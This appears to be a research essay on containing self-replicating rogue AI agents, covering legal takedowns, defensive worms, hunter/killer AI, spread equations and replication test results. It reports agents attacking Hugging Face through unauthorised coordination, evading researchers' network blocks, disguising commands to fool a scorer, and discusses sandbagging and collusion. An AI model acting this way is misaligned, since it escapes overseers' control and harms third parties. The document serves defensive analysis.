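Even the most capable model can't order a bank to freeze an account, and a company that ignores the warnings can keep taking the agent's money. If an agent holds cryptocurrency directly, no bank can freeze its funds, although it still needs a company that will accept the payment. Closing accounts also doesn't stop agents on stolen machines, because the lawful owner pays the bill.

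### Action by cloud and network providers

A cloud company owns the computers it rents out, so it can switch off a server and keep a copy of the disk for investigators. An agent running on that server loses its chips, memory and connection at once, whatever it was designed to do. This is much simpler than removing an agent from a computer in someone's home.

It is hard to know which server to switch off, because a rogue agent and a lawful customer's agent both run a model, write commands and contact other machines. Even an agent that scans the internet for weak passwords may belong to a security company doing authorised research. Looking inside the server would settle many cases, but customers store medical records and trade secrets there and expect the provider not to read them. Frontier AI could examine what a server does from the outside and reserve intrusive checks for the few servers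 that look dangerous. But it would also make it practical to run intrusive checks on every customer, and many customers would oppose allowing them for that reason.

Internet providers know less about what runs on a machine, but they know which of their customers connect to a given address. If many infected computers take instructions from one server, providers can block it or the company hosting it can take it offline. In 2003, the Sobig.F worm was due to make infected computers fetch new instructions from 20 servers. According to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*, investigators took 19 of them offline before that happened, and the last one only directed the computers to a pornographic website.

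Sobig.F depended on a fixed list of servers. The agents that Air and colleagues tested carried their own weights and harness, so each copy could keep running when the others stopped. Blocking one address would do little to stop agents like these, though it might help if they coordinated through a shared website, as some of the agents that escaped OpenAI's control did.

Providers will act faster if they have agreed in advance on what counts as evidence and whom to call. Without such an agreement, the defender in the example with 125 servers would have to persuade 30 companies one at a time, while the agent rented new machines from companies the defender had not yet reached. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare quick, flexible containment measures, and that governments and companies coordinate better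 across industries and borders.

### Seizure under a warrant

If a machine's owner refuses to help, or is the criminal who launched the agent, police can ask a judge for permission to seize the machine. Seizure is often the surest way to stop a particular copy because a computer in an evidence room has no power or network connection. Investigators may also learn from the disk where the agent copied itself and who received its earnings.

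Frontier AI can speed up an investigation by comparing payment records, network logs and electricity use to suggest where a machine is, and by reading a seized disk in hours instead of weeks. Police officers still have to enter the building and seize the machine, and a judge has to find the evidence convincing. An AI's conclusion that an agent is probably in one of 200 houses is unlikely to justify searching all of them.

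Seizure makes sense when an agent runs on a few valuable machines, such as a rack of gaming cards a criminal bought for the purpose. It is poorly suited to an agent on 40,000 hijacked computers, because the owners are victims and losing their computers would harm most of them more than the agent had.

### Removing an agent from a distance

Many owners already let companies change the software on their computers through antivirus programs and automatic updates, so a defender who works with those companies can reach a very large number of machines with permission. Frontier AI could examine a captured copy of a rogue agent, write a program to remove it, and test that program on many different virtual computers before release. If the agent changed itself to avoid detection, the AI could update the removal program the same day.

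The owners most likely to have a problem are often those whose protection is out of date. To remove malicious software from their machines without asking them, American police can use Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Under this rule, one judge can authorise remote searches of computers in other court districts, and the seizure or copying of information stored on them. Three conditions apply:

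- police must be investigating a violation of the part of federal computer crime law that deals with damage to computers;
- somebody must have damaged the computers without authorisation;
- the computers must be in at least five districts.

In 2021, the FBI sought to use the rule to remove web shells, small programs that gave hackers continuing access, from Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States (Justice Department court papers, 2021). It also applied under the rule for a warrant against Emotet, another malicious program. The warrant, published with *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (Newman, 2021), barred the FBI from copying content or altering how the computers worked, except in the ways the warrant listed.

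The best-documented clean-up involved PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government used to steal files. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted it from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

The operation did not need much compute. PlugX regularly contacted a server for instructions, and French police had gained access to that server. PlugX's makers had included a command that made it delete itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* credits the French police and Sekoia.io, a French security company, with developing the method that the FBI adopted. When an infected computer made contact, the FBI and the French police checked that its internet address was American and then sent the command. The FBI had tested the command to make sure that it did not affect anything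 else on the computer.

The FBI needed nine 14-day warrants between 28 August 2024 and 3 January 2025, and cleaned an average of about 33 computers and networks a day over that period. The pace depended partly on the victims, because the FBI could clean a machine only when it was switched on and contacted the server.

It is uncertain how much of the infection this removed. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, an FBI agent swore that at least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The number of infected computers could be higher or lower, since one computer can have many addresses over a year and several computers can share one. In December 2024, almost four months into the operation, the agent still expected to find numerous infected machines. PlugX also spread through USB drives, and the FBI could not clean drives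 that were disconnected.

The FBI could clean only computers in the United States, the one country its warrants covered. Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware* reports that researchers had identified PlugX in more than 170 countries. French police could share the method, but each country had to decide whether to use it. An unsigned news report, *FBI deletes PlugX malware from over 4,200 computers*, lists six countries where the French-led campaign had removed the program, all in the European Union. The list may be incomplete, but the campaign probably did not reach most of the affected countries.

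The warrants also barred the FBI from reading files or changing anything else on victims' computers in the United States. The FBI had to make a reasonable effort to notify the owners, which it did through their internet providers, but the court let it delay notice until 11 January 2025. The FBI had argued that early publicity would give the hackers time to change the program. A rogue agent could notice its copies disappearing without any publicity, so secrecy would protect an operation against it for much less time.

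An agent that has broken into thousands of computers across the country seems to meet the conditions of Rule 41. But if a criminal has bought the machines, or an agent has rented and paid for them, nobody has damaged them without authorisation, so police would probably need another legal basis, such as an ordinary warrant for each place. If nobody had launched the agent on purpose, a court might also have to decide what crime police were investigating.

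A private developer has even less freedom. The same federal law makes it a crime to intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation by sending it a program or command. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and protected computers include some machines outside the United States. A company that deleted a rogue agent from a stranger's server without permission or a warrant would seem to risk prosecution, even if it meant well. If the server were in another country, the company could also break that country's law and provoke its government.

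Frontier AI would not have made the judge sign sooner or given the FBI authority in other countries. It could make remote removal possible when the malicious program lacks a convenient delete command, as a rogue agent probably would. The defending AI would then have to work on each machine directly, which would give it more chances to make mistakes. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would attack a service outside its assigned task. The model avoided doing so in 99.93% of runs without special safety instructions and in every run with them. Even an error rate as low as 0.07% would mean about 28 mistakes over 40,000 machines, at one run per machine.

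### The worm that removed another worm

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Somebody then released a second worm, known as Welchia or Nachi, which entered computers through the same flaw without their owners' permission, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Like Blaster, it spread between computers without any help from the user.

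Welchia infected hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003). It did some of its worst damage on a US Navy network that Blaster had not harmed. The Navy's updated antivirus software had kept Blaster out but did not yet recognise Welchia. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the worm infected thousands of machines and brought web services on 50,000 Navy computers almost to a standstill. The Navy contained it the next day and had to clean the infected systems. According to an early report cited by the computer security researcher Weaver in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), three-quarters of the Navy and Marine Corps network was out of use. Weaver thought the episode should end any discussion of "defensive worms".

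On 23 September, five weeks after its release, Welchia got into the State Department's network in Washington. Officials isolated the system that checks visa applicants against nearly 15 million records of suspected terrorists and criminals. The system was unavailable for nine hours, during which the United States could not issue visas anywhere. Some early reports said the visa system itself was infected, but a department spokeswoman denied this in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* and described the shutdown as a precaution.

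David Perry of the security company Trend Micro told Time that "virus writers don't do quality assurance". The worm's main fault appeared only when many copies ran at once. One computer can download Microsoft's patch without trouble, but thousands downloading it together can use up all the capacity of a company's network.

A frontier AI could do much better quality assurance than Welchia's author. It could test on a simulated large network, limit how fast copies spread and schedule downloads for the middle of the night. But it would still enter machines without knowing what they were for. Restarting a computer that runs hospital equipment might interrupt surgery, even though the same restart would be harmless on an office computer. The AI may be unable to tell which kind of computer it is entering until it is already inside.

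The Navy also had a less intrusive option. Microsoft had published the patch about a month earlier, but the Navy was still testing it because previous patches had caused problems, and had planned to install it the week Welchia arrived. An AI that completed those tests in a day would have protected the Navy from both worms, on the Navy's own computers and with its permission.

### RAND's digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

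In a RAND paper from November 2025, Vermeer considers a more ambitious version of Welchia's approach. After a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread across machines around the world, "tool AI" would enter the infected machines. By "tool AI" he means narrow systems whose autonomy developers have removed or restricted. One tool would deprive the rogue AI of computing resources, and the other would delete it.

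Vermeer calls the first tool digital vermin and credits the idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation into real computers. Vermeer turns the idea into a weapon. He treats the world's computers as an ecosystem that a new form of life, the rogue AI, is taking over, and people would deliberately release a pest into it. The vermin would copy themselves to as many machines as possible and occupy their processors with useless calculations, much as some criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. This would leave the rogue AI with less and less computing power to do harm.

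Vermeer says the vermin would need to get into new systems, stay there and run programs. They would also need to modify themselves well enough to survive in different environments and compete with the rogue AI. Ideally, they would have a way for people to shut them down after the crisis, but he treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find it and use it against the vermin.

Vermeer considers the first requirement practical, because if a rogue AI can break into computers, developers can presumably build a tool that can too. This assumes that the rogue AI has not secured the machines after breaking in. Welchia tried to patch the flaw through which it had entered, and a rogue AI that did the same would shut out any vermin that relied on that flaw. He is less sure about the second requirement, since a sufficiently intelligent AI might adapt faster than the vermin and wipe them out.

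The vermin would also harm the machines' owners. If a rogue agent is using half of a hospital's computing power, a program that takes the other half keeps it from the hospital as well as the agent. This might be acceptable in the extreme emergency that Vermeer has in mind, but not as a response to a ransomware agent.

Hunter/killer AI, the tool meant to delete the rogue AI, is more selective than the vermin and must meet three requirements. Like the vermin, it must be able to enter systems and keep running there. It must be capable enough to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and may have a lot of compute. It must also remain under human control or be effectively aligned. Vermeer fears that the last two requirements may be incompatible.

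Vermeer sees one important advantage that could make up for the limits people would place on such a tool. A rogue AI would probably have to gather compute from scattered devices and overcome each one's defences, while the hunter's operators could give it whole data centres from the start. He adds that this advantage holds only if an AI's capability depends in practice on how much compute it has.

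OpenAI's work on Linux suggests that this condition holds for part of the job. The company spent $1.2 million to find 948 flaws, and could presumably have found more by spending more. A well-funded hunter could likewise study a captured copy of the rogue AI, try thousands of ways of removing it and choose the safest. Compute is less useful once the hunter has to act, because a larger data centre does not help it get into a machine that has no flaw it can use or that the owner has disconnected.

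Where the hunter runs also matters. If it stays in the data centre and sends commands over the internet, it keeps its compute advantage, but the rogue AI can try to cut the connection. If it copies itself to the infected machine, it must fit into whatever memory is left there. On a 24 GB gaming card, it would share the memory with the agent it was trying to delete, so it would have to be a small model, perhaps no better than the agent's own. Digital vermin have the same limitation, because they can deny a machine's resources to the rogue AI only by running on it. Their makers could use a data centre to design and test them, but not to strengthen each copy after release.

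Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative, though more likely to work than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, and he suggests combining the options. AI tools might attack the rogue AI first, and internet restrictions could then make it harder for surviving copies to spread and coordinate. Nuclear pulses would be a last resort.

This cautious endorsement is weaker than it sounds because he did not compare AI tools with closing accounts, issuing warrants or asking cloud companies to switch off servers. Those measures need cooperation that may be missing in the catastrophe he describes. But the 30 companies in the earlier example could stop all 125 copies of the agent without anyone releasing a self-spreading program.

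## Whether removal can outpace copying

To stop an agent that copies itself, a defender must remove copies faster than new ones appear, and must start before there are too many to handle. The agent might rent another 50 servers while the 30 cloud companies are deciding whether to act. Simple epidemic equations give the required removal speed, and laboratory tests give some idea of how fast real agents would spread.

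### Doubling time and removal rate

Suppose that a population of N agents doubles every T days when nobody interferes. Each agent then adds copies at an average rate of b = ln 2 ÷ T per day, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If the defender removes agents at an average rate of m per agent per day, the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − m)N.

The population shrinks only if the removal rate m is greater than ln 2 ÷ T, where T is the agents' doubling time. To stop the growth, the defender has to remove about 9% of the agents every day if they double weekly, or half of them every day if they double daily.

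The same condition is easier to remember using a half-life, H, the time the defender takes to remove half of any given group of copies. The population shrinks if H is shorter than the agents' doubling time, T. A defender with a half-life of ten days will therefore shrink a population that would otherwise double every two weeks, but not one that would double every week. Removal is still useful in the second case, because it lengthens the doubling time from 7 days to about 23.

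If agents double in number every T days, a delay of d days before removal begins multiplies their starting number by 2^(d/T). Ten agents that double daily number 5,120 after nine days, while ten that double weekly number about 24. OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after the attack began.

Delay does the most damage when the defender can handle only a fixed number of machines a day. If that number is C and the population of agents doubles every T days, the agents add copies faster than the defender removes them once the population exceeds C × T ÷ ln 2. The FBI's removal of PlugX averaged about 33 computers and networks a day. At that pace, a defender could shrink a population that doubles weekly only if it had fewer than about 330 members. Ten agents would pass that number in about five weeks if left alone, and the defender would then fall further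 behind every day. Frontier AI could raise C where the limit is people's time, as in analysing a captured copy or testing a removal program, but not where the defender is waiting for a warrant.

A single coordinated sweep that removes 99% of the copies sets the population back by 6.6 doublings. The agents would recover in about 46 days if they double weekly, or in less than a week if they double daily, so keeping their numbers down requires steady removal or another sweep.

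Steady removal still won't reach zero if people keep launching new agents from published weights. With s new launches a day, the rate of change becomes

dN/dt = s + (b − m)N,

and when m is greater than b the population settles at s ÷ (m − b). Suppose that criminals launch five agents a day, the agents double weekly, and the defender has a half-life of three and a half days. About 50 agents will then be running at any time. The defender has contained their spread but has not neutralised them, and can get the number lower only by removing agents faster, slowing their copying or discouraging the people who launch them.

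### A limited supply of machines

No population can double for long without running out of machines. Let K be the number of machines that the agents could use, and suppose that they try these machines at random. As the machines fill up, more and more attempts hit one that already holds a copy, so

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − mN.

If the agents copy themselves faster than defenders remove them (b > m), their population rises until it levels off at K(1 − m/b), which equals K(1 − T/H). With 100,000 usable machines (K), a doubling time of a week (T) and a half-life of ten days (H), the agents end up on 30,000 machines.

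Repairing machines before the agents arrive lowers that level. If owners repair a share p of the machines, the agents settle at K(1 − p − T/H), or die out if that is zero or less. In the example, repairing 30% of the machines would leave 70,000 infected if no agents were removed. Removal alone would leave 30,000. Doing both would leave none, so a defender should not dismiss either measure just because it would fail alone. A program like digital vermin, which fills a machine so that nothing else can run there, has the same effect on the agents as a repair, but the owner loses the use of the machine.

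The number of usable machines also changes, rising whenever somebody discovers a new flaw and falling as owners install the patch. For agents that rent servers, the number depends on their income and how many providers will accept them as customers.

Under these formulas, slow agents can end up on more machines than fast ones if they hide well enough. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off between speed and stealth, since an agent that sends files of several gigabytes to each new machine leaves a visible trace on the network. The share of usable machines that agents finally occupy depends only on the ratio of T to H. Agents that double every two months and hide so well that half of them survive for two years would eventually occupy 92% of the usable machines, three times as many as the faster agents in the example. If they started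 with ten copies, the defender would have more than two years to notice them.

### One worm against another

After the worm outbreaks of the early 2000s, several computer scientists calculated whether one self-copying program could remove another. *Comparing passive and active worm defenses* (Liljenstam and Nicol, 2004) separates passive measures, which block or slow a worm, from active ones, which patch machines or remove infections. In the equations above, passive measures reduce b, while active ones increase m or reduce K.

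*Model-Based Analysis of Two Fighting Worms* takes its starting point from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In their basic form, with x rogue agents and y hunters, they are

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy.

Here α is the rate at which rogue agents copy themselves and β is the chance per day that a given hunter finds and deletes a given agent. Hunters multiply when they find agents, at a rate set by δ, and disappear at rate γ.

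The number of rogue agents falls whenever there are more than α ÷ β hunters, where α is the rate at which each agent copies itself and β is the rate at which one hunter finds and removes any given agent. Suppose the agents double in number every week and could be on any of a million machines, and each hunter checks 100 machines a day at random. The defender then needs about 990 hunters. That number is the same for ten rogue agents as for 10,000, because it depends on how quickly the hunters can check all the machines where an agent might be.

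Whether both populations persist depends largely on what the hunters do when rogue agents become scarce. If hunters delete themselves after finding nothing for a while, as a careful designer might want, their number falls below 990 and the surviving agents multiply again. The two populations then rise and fall in turn. If the hunters never disappear (γ = 0) and there are enough of them, the number of rogue agents falls towards zero. The equations allow fractions of an agent, but a real population has only whole ones, so it might also die out by chance at a low point in the cycle, provided nobody launched another.

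A defender who wants few hunters on other people's computers therefore faces a conflict. According to *Two Fighting Worms*, earlier researchers looked for ways to limit the number of hunters without making them less effective. One way is to make each hunter check machines faster, which increases β.

Two programs can also compete for machines without attacking each other. Each population can grow only while the share of free machines exceeds its ratio of T to H. That ratio is 0.7 for the rogue agents in the earlier example and 0.1 for a rival program that doubles every two days and has a half-life of 20 days. The rival would keep spreading until only 10% of the machines were free. The rogue agents would then die out, but the rival would be running on 90,000 of the 100,000 machines.

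This kind of exclusion fails when the rogue agents have machines that the rival cannot enter, such as servers they pay for or computers in a country that blocks the defender. They survive there and return once the rival is gone. Something similar happened in 2001, when a second worm, Code Red II, drove the original Code Red worm off the machines they both infected. Code Red II then stopped, as its author had programmed it to, and the original came back.

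Other work from the period tested more practical designs. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a method for turning a captured worm into an "anti-worm" that disinfects the machines the original had infected. They simulated it against Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, and examined several ways of spreading it and the load it put on the network. In *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, Nicol and Liljenstam proved that the active defences they studied can be ranked by how well they can fight worms. They thought legal and ethical questions might have held back such defences on the internet, but that a company or government agency might use them immediately on a network it owned.

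An anti-worm built from a captured worm can follow it from machine to machine because the worm always enters in the same few ways. An AI agent can work out a different attack for each machine, so capturing one copy may reveal how that copy got in but not how the next one will.

### How fast agents copied themselves in tests

The UK AI Security Institute's tests measure whether a model can do parts of self-replication, not how quickly it would spread. In December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a rise in success rates from under 5% to over 60% in two years on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The leading models of summer 2025 were best at simplified versions of obtaining money and compute, and struggled more to copy themselves onto a machine and keep their access to it. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where an agent must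 complete the steps in sequence undetected. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

Five months later, Air and colleagues published results for the whole sequence, tested against easy targets they had built. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, broke in and installed a working model in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both installed another developer's open-weight model because they could not access Claude's own weights. Among the models that copied themselves, Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, did best, succeeding in 33% of runs on a single A100 chip. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Each server had a different kind of flaw.

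Copying took 30 to 60 minutes each time. If every agent tried one server an hour and succeeded a third of the time, the population would double every 2.4 hours and grow from one to a million in two days. Actual spread would be slower, because finding suitable targets, which the test left out, would probably take up most of the doubling time.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an AI worm work out for itself how to spread through an isolated network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows computers and household devices, each with common security weaknesses. The worm used an open-weight model that runs on a single chip. In 15 separate seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, with chains of up to seven generations. Growing from one copy to about 21 in a week takes 4.4 doublings, or one about every 1.6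 days. The early doublings may have been faster, since fewer uninfected machines remained as the worm spread.

More than a third of the machines never received a copy, even though the researchers had planted weaknesses in all of them. Only a few of the infected machines had a chip that could run the model, and copies on the other machines sent their queries to those few. A defender who cleaned those machines first could therefore disable several copies at a time, although no single machine controlled the worm.

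The worm read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended. Owners would have to patch within days of an advisory to stay ahead of an agent like this. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of concealment, so a criminal's version could be harder to find.

Cheap household devices are slower. In Anthropic's October 2026 tests, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, spread to all eight emulated devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, was far too large for the devices, so it installed a much smaller model on each one. No other open-weight model that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without its help.

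Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting a replicator on such devices to have "a doubling time of days". That seems plausible given the speed of the 15 television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. If taking over new devices required 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the boxes would need a day and a half to produce them, and would have to capture 15 more boxes to double. Anthropic's trend suggests that models small enough for cheap devices could match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026.

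An agent could copy itself much faster if it didn't have to copy the model. TechRadar mentions a version that steals people's login details and uses them to run on a commercial AI service. This version only has to copy some small files, but the provider can stop every copy by closing the stolen accounts once it has identified them.

### The scenario of 100,000 rogue agents

The same equations can convert the population figures in Ånestrand's May 2025 scenario into doubling times. In the scenario, the first rogue agents appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November. If ten agents had started in mid-June, they would have had to double every 11 or 12 days to reach that number. The population reaches a million in early 2027, which implies a doubling time of about six weeks, and 1.7 million by the middle of that year, when it is doubling about every four months. Ånestrand expects growth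 to slow as the agents approach "saturation", the point at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult. K represents this limit in the equations.

The scenario also includes an example of exclusion, in which a more capable model leaks in early 2027 and soon replaces most of the rogue agents then running. The 3% of agents with destructive goals never disappear, partly because agents from the other groups keep turning destructive. Near the end, the United States and China introduce secure hardware to deny rogue agents compute, which would reduce K to almost zero.

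Ånestrand's scenario was more accurate about capability than about spread. In it, a model can replicate by early 2026 and an open model can do so about six months later, which roughly fits Air and colleagues' results. But the wave that follows in the scenario had not appeared by December. Its absence is as consistent with a late start as with a permanent obstacle, because a population that doubles every 11 or 12 days can grow from ten to 100,000 in five months.

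The next table shows how much each doubling time matters during a delay of nine days.

| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Ten agents after nine days |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Guan and colleagues' test network | 1.6 days | about 490 |
| Anthropic's "days" for household devices, taken as three | 3 days | 80 |
| First months of Ånestrand's scenario | 11 to 12 days | about 17 |

### Detection and response in 2026

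Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If agents copied themselves as fast as Guan and colleagues' worm, ten of them would become about 760 in that time. The incidents of 2026 are a more recent test of how quickly people notice and stop AI agents.

Developers and evaluators launched the agents in these incidents, paid for their chips, and could stop them by halting inference. The incidents are evidence about d and about who is in a position to act, but they provide no estimate of T because the agents were not self-sustaining populations on widely held hardware.

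The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Sharma (2026), in *From chatbots to hackers*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and according to The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared*, the announcement described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

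OpenAI was running the agents, but it noticed the attack later than Hugging Face did. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. It concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but did not know that it needed to. Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems, and it did not know whose they were, although its chief executive suspected a frontier developer.

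Hugging Face also contained the attack. *SKYNET*, an excitable ModernityNews article that gives some detail, reports that the company's security systems and AI tools reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Hugging Face then closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced its credentials. AI seems to have helped most with noticing and understanding the attack, while the measures that ended it were ordinary ones that owners can take on their own computers without anyone's permission.

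An agent's logs could mislead defenders who rely on them. AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that in about 7% of the transcripts independent investigators reviewed, agents disguised their commands so that they appeared to run one instruction while running another. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the same trick could work on a security team.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, nine days later, it announced the three break-ins by Claude models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had used AI agents to save time on the search, and that the agents had missed a set of transcripts. These contained the fourth case, which Anthropic found about seven months after it happened, and only after the company had begun assembling transcripts for outside investigators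 in August.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need more than 70 working years to finish, so this is good evidence that AI can speed up detection where records exist. But if a self-sustaining agent is running on a stolen server, defenders have no transcripts to search and must rely on what its victims and network providers notice.

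The AI Security Institute reported other alarming agent behaviour that summer, according to ITPro. More cases came to light over the following weeks, some long after they happened. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* lists a June intrusion into Australia's public health insurance system. The prime minister announced it in September and blamed OpenAI's agents. By then OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its agents might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services.

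On 20 October, about 40 agents belonging to the research company Trajectory Labs began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private test records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch AI noticed, set up a test address for the agents and opened a "hotline" where they could write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch AI had counted 36,411 requests to the test address and 487 messages. Trajectory Labs later moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy, found the real server's address and connected to it again. When the researchers blocked that connection, the agents tried other routes.

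The blocks delayed these agents but didn't stop them. Trajectory Labs could still end the experiment, which was a surer way to stop them. In the equations, a block that an agent can get around reduces b for a few minutes, while switching the agent off removes it permanently.

The closest case to the threat from widely held hardware is criminals' use of ARTEX, an open-source AI tool. According to AND Magazine, an FBI alert of 13 November warned that hackers were using it to automate break-ins, from the first survey of a target to the theft of its data. Anyone can run such a tool, and no developer can stop them by closing an account. But the tool doesn't need to copy itself to the victim's machine to steal data. As long as criminals start each agent themselves, the number of agents grows only as fast as they launch them, and an arrest can still reduce it. That would change if somebody combined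 a tool like ARTEX with the self-copying that Guan and colleagues demonstrated.

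## How well aligned the defending AI would have to be

Compute helps the defenders only if the AI running on it works for them. A model that works at half effort wastes half of that compute, and a model that changes sides gives it to the attackers. In July 2026, developers lost track of agents on their own servers, even though they could have ended a run at any time. A defending AI would face an opponent trying to mislead it, sometimes on machines its operators could not switch off.

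### What operators must be able to rely on

A defending AI has to stay within its authorised scope even when it could do the job better by leaving it. For example, it might be authorised to act only on one cloud company's servers, and the rogue agent might move to another company's. Following it there would be easy to justify but would be a crime in many countries. Tests that a model can pass within its limits reveal little about whether it would follow, because they give it no reason to cross those limits.

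The AI must also try its best when nobody is checking. Developers call deliberately poor work "sandbagging". One glaring failure would attract attention, but a model could also do slightly worse on thousands of tasks, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats as a separate threat called "diffuse sandbagging". A defender that deliberately overlooked one rogue copy in 50 would look like any other imperfect tool, but the surviving copies could rebuild the population.

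Manipulation is harder to guard against here than in office work. To find out what a rogue agent has done, the defending AI must read the agent's files, logs and messages, and the agent may have written any of them to manipulate the defender. They could contain prompt injections, or a plausible story that the agent is part of an authorised security test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. That helps, but a rogue agent can keep trying new approaches for as long as its machine is running.

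A defending AI must not side with the agents it opposes, even if they are copies of the same model that were stolen or escaped from a test. If the defender and those copies share a goal that their developer did not intend, each has a reason to help the other. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages before attacking Hugging Face cooperated in ways nobody had authorised. But they were all working on the same kind of task, so their cooperation is only indirect evidence of what copies on opposite sides would do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model looks for messages from other agents and whether it engages with them.

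Operators also have to be able to correct or stop the AI. A corrigible system, under a Machine Intelligence Research Institute definition that Dai quoted, also does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, the system should repair it or at least tell them. It must also preserve their control over any new systems it creates, which would matter a lot for a defending AI that copied itself.

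A defending AI would not have to share all of its operators' values. Barak wants models to care about people but still follow clear instructions, as a judge applies a clear law, and to use moral intuition only where clear instructions are lacking. Another researcher replied that caring about people should count for more than that, because people cannot put everything they want into words. A defending AI would often face cases that its instructions don't cover. Its operators may forbid it to restart hospital equipment, but they can't list every unlabelled computer that a hospital depends on.

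### Flaws that every copy shares

Running more copies makes a defence more reliable only if the copies fail independently. Say that n copies of a model examine the same server, and that a rogue agent's disguise fools each copy with probability f. There is also a probability c that the agent has found a disguise that fools them all. The chance that no copy notices the agent is then

c + (1 − c)fⁿ.

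With f at 10% and c at 2%, one copy misses the agent about 12% of the time, three copies miss it about 2.1% of the time, and a thousand copies still miss it 2% of the time. A defender with more compute can run more copies, but after the first few, only lowering c makes much difference.

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they are even more alike than people with the same training. Products with different names can share flaws too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which is open to all users, and Mythos, which approved organisations can apply for, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A weakness found in Fable may therefore also exist in Mythos.

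Shared flaws are most dangerous when they affect a model's goals. If 2% of the defenders' copies turned against them independently, a 99 to 1 advantage would shrink to about 97 to 3, which is still overwhelming. If instead there were a 2% chance that one flaw turned every copy, the average loss would be the same, but the defenders would either keep their full advantage or lose every copy at once, which could end the contest.

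One participant in the discussion of Barak's essay expected AI populations to be far more uniform than human ones, because the most powerful system could copy itself onto most of the available compute. The participant thought that if people failed to align such systems, different ones would go wrong for the same reason. Another agreed that people underestimate this uniformity, but thought developers could create real differences in values by generating training data for that purpose.

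Defenders could lower c by using models from several developers, with some loss of quality. A weaker model may miss the best model's mistakes. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, and a model trained on a competitor's outputs may pick up its blind spots. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying to protect Claude from this practice, known as distillation.

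If thousands of rogue agents run the same open-weight model, they too may share a weakness. Defenders can download the model and study it on their own chips to look for one. The agents can't study a defending model this way as long as its weights stay private.

### Whether a restrained AI can win

Vermeer fears that a hunter/killer AI could not be both effective and under control, because it might lose if it had less independence than the rogue AI. He considers pairing it with a second AI as a guardrail, but worries that the guardrail would hold it back too much. A critic of Christiano's post made a similar complaint about aligned AI in general. Safety measures such as acting cautiously and waiting for a person's approval make a system less powerful, a loss that researchers call the "alignment tax".

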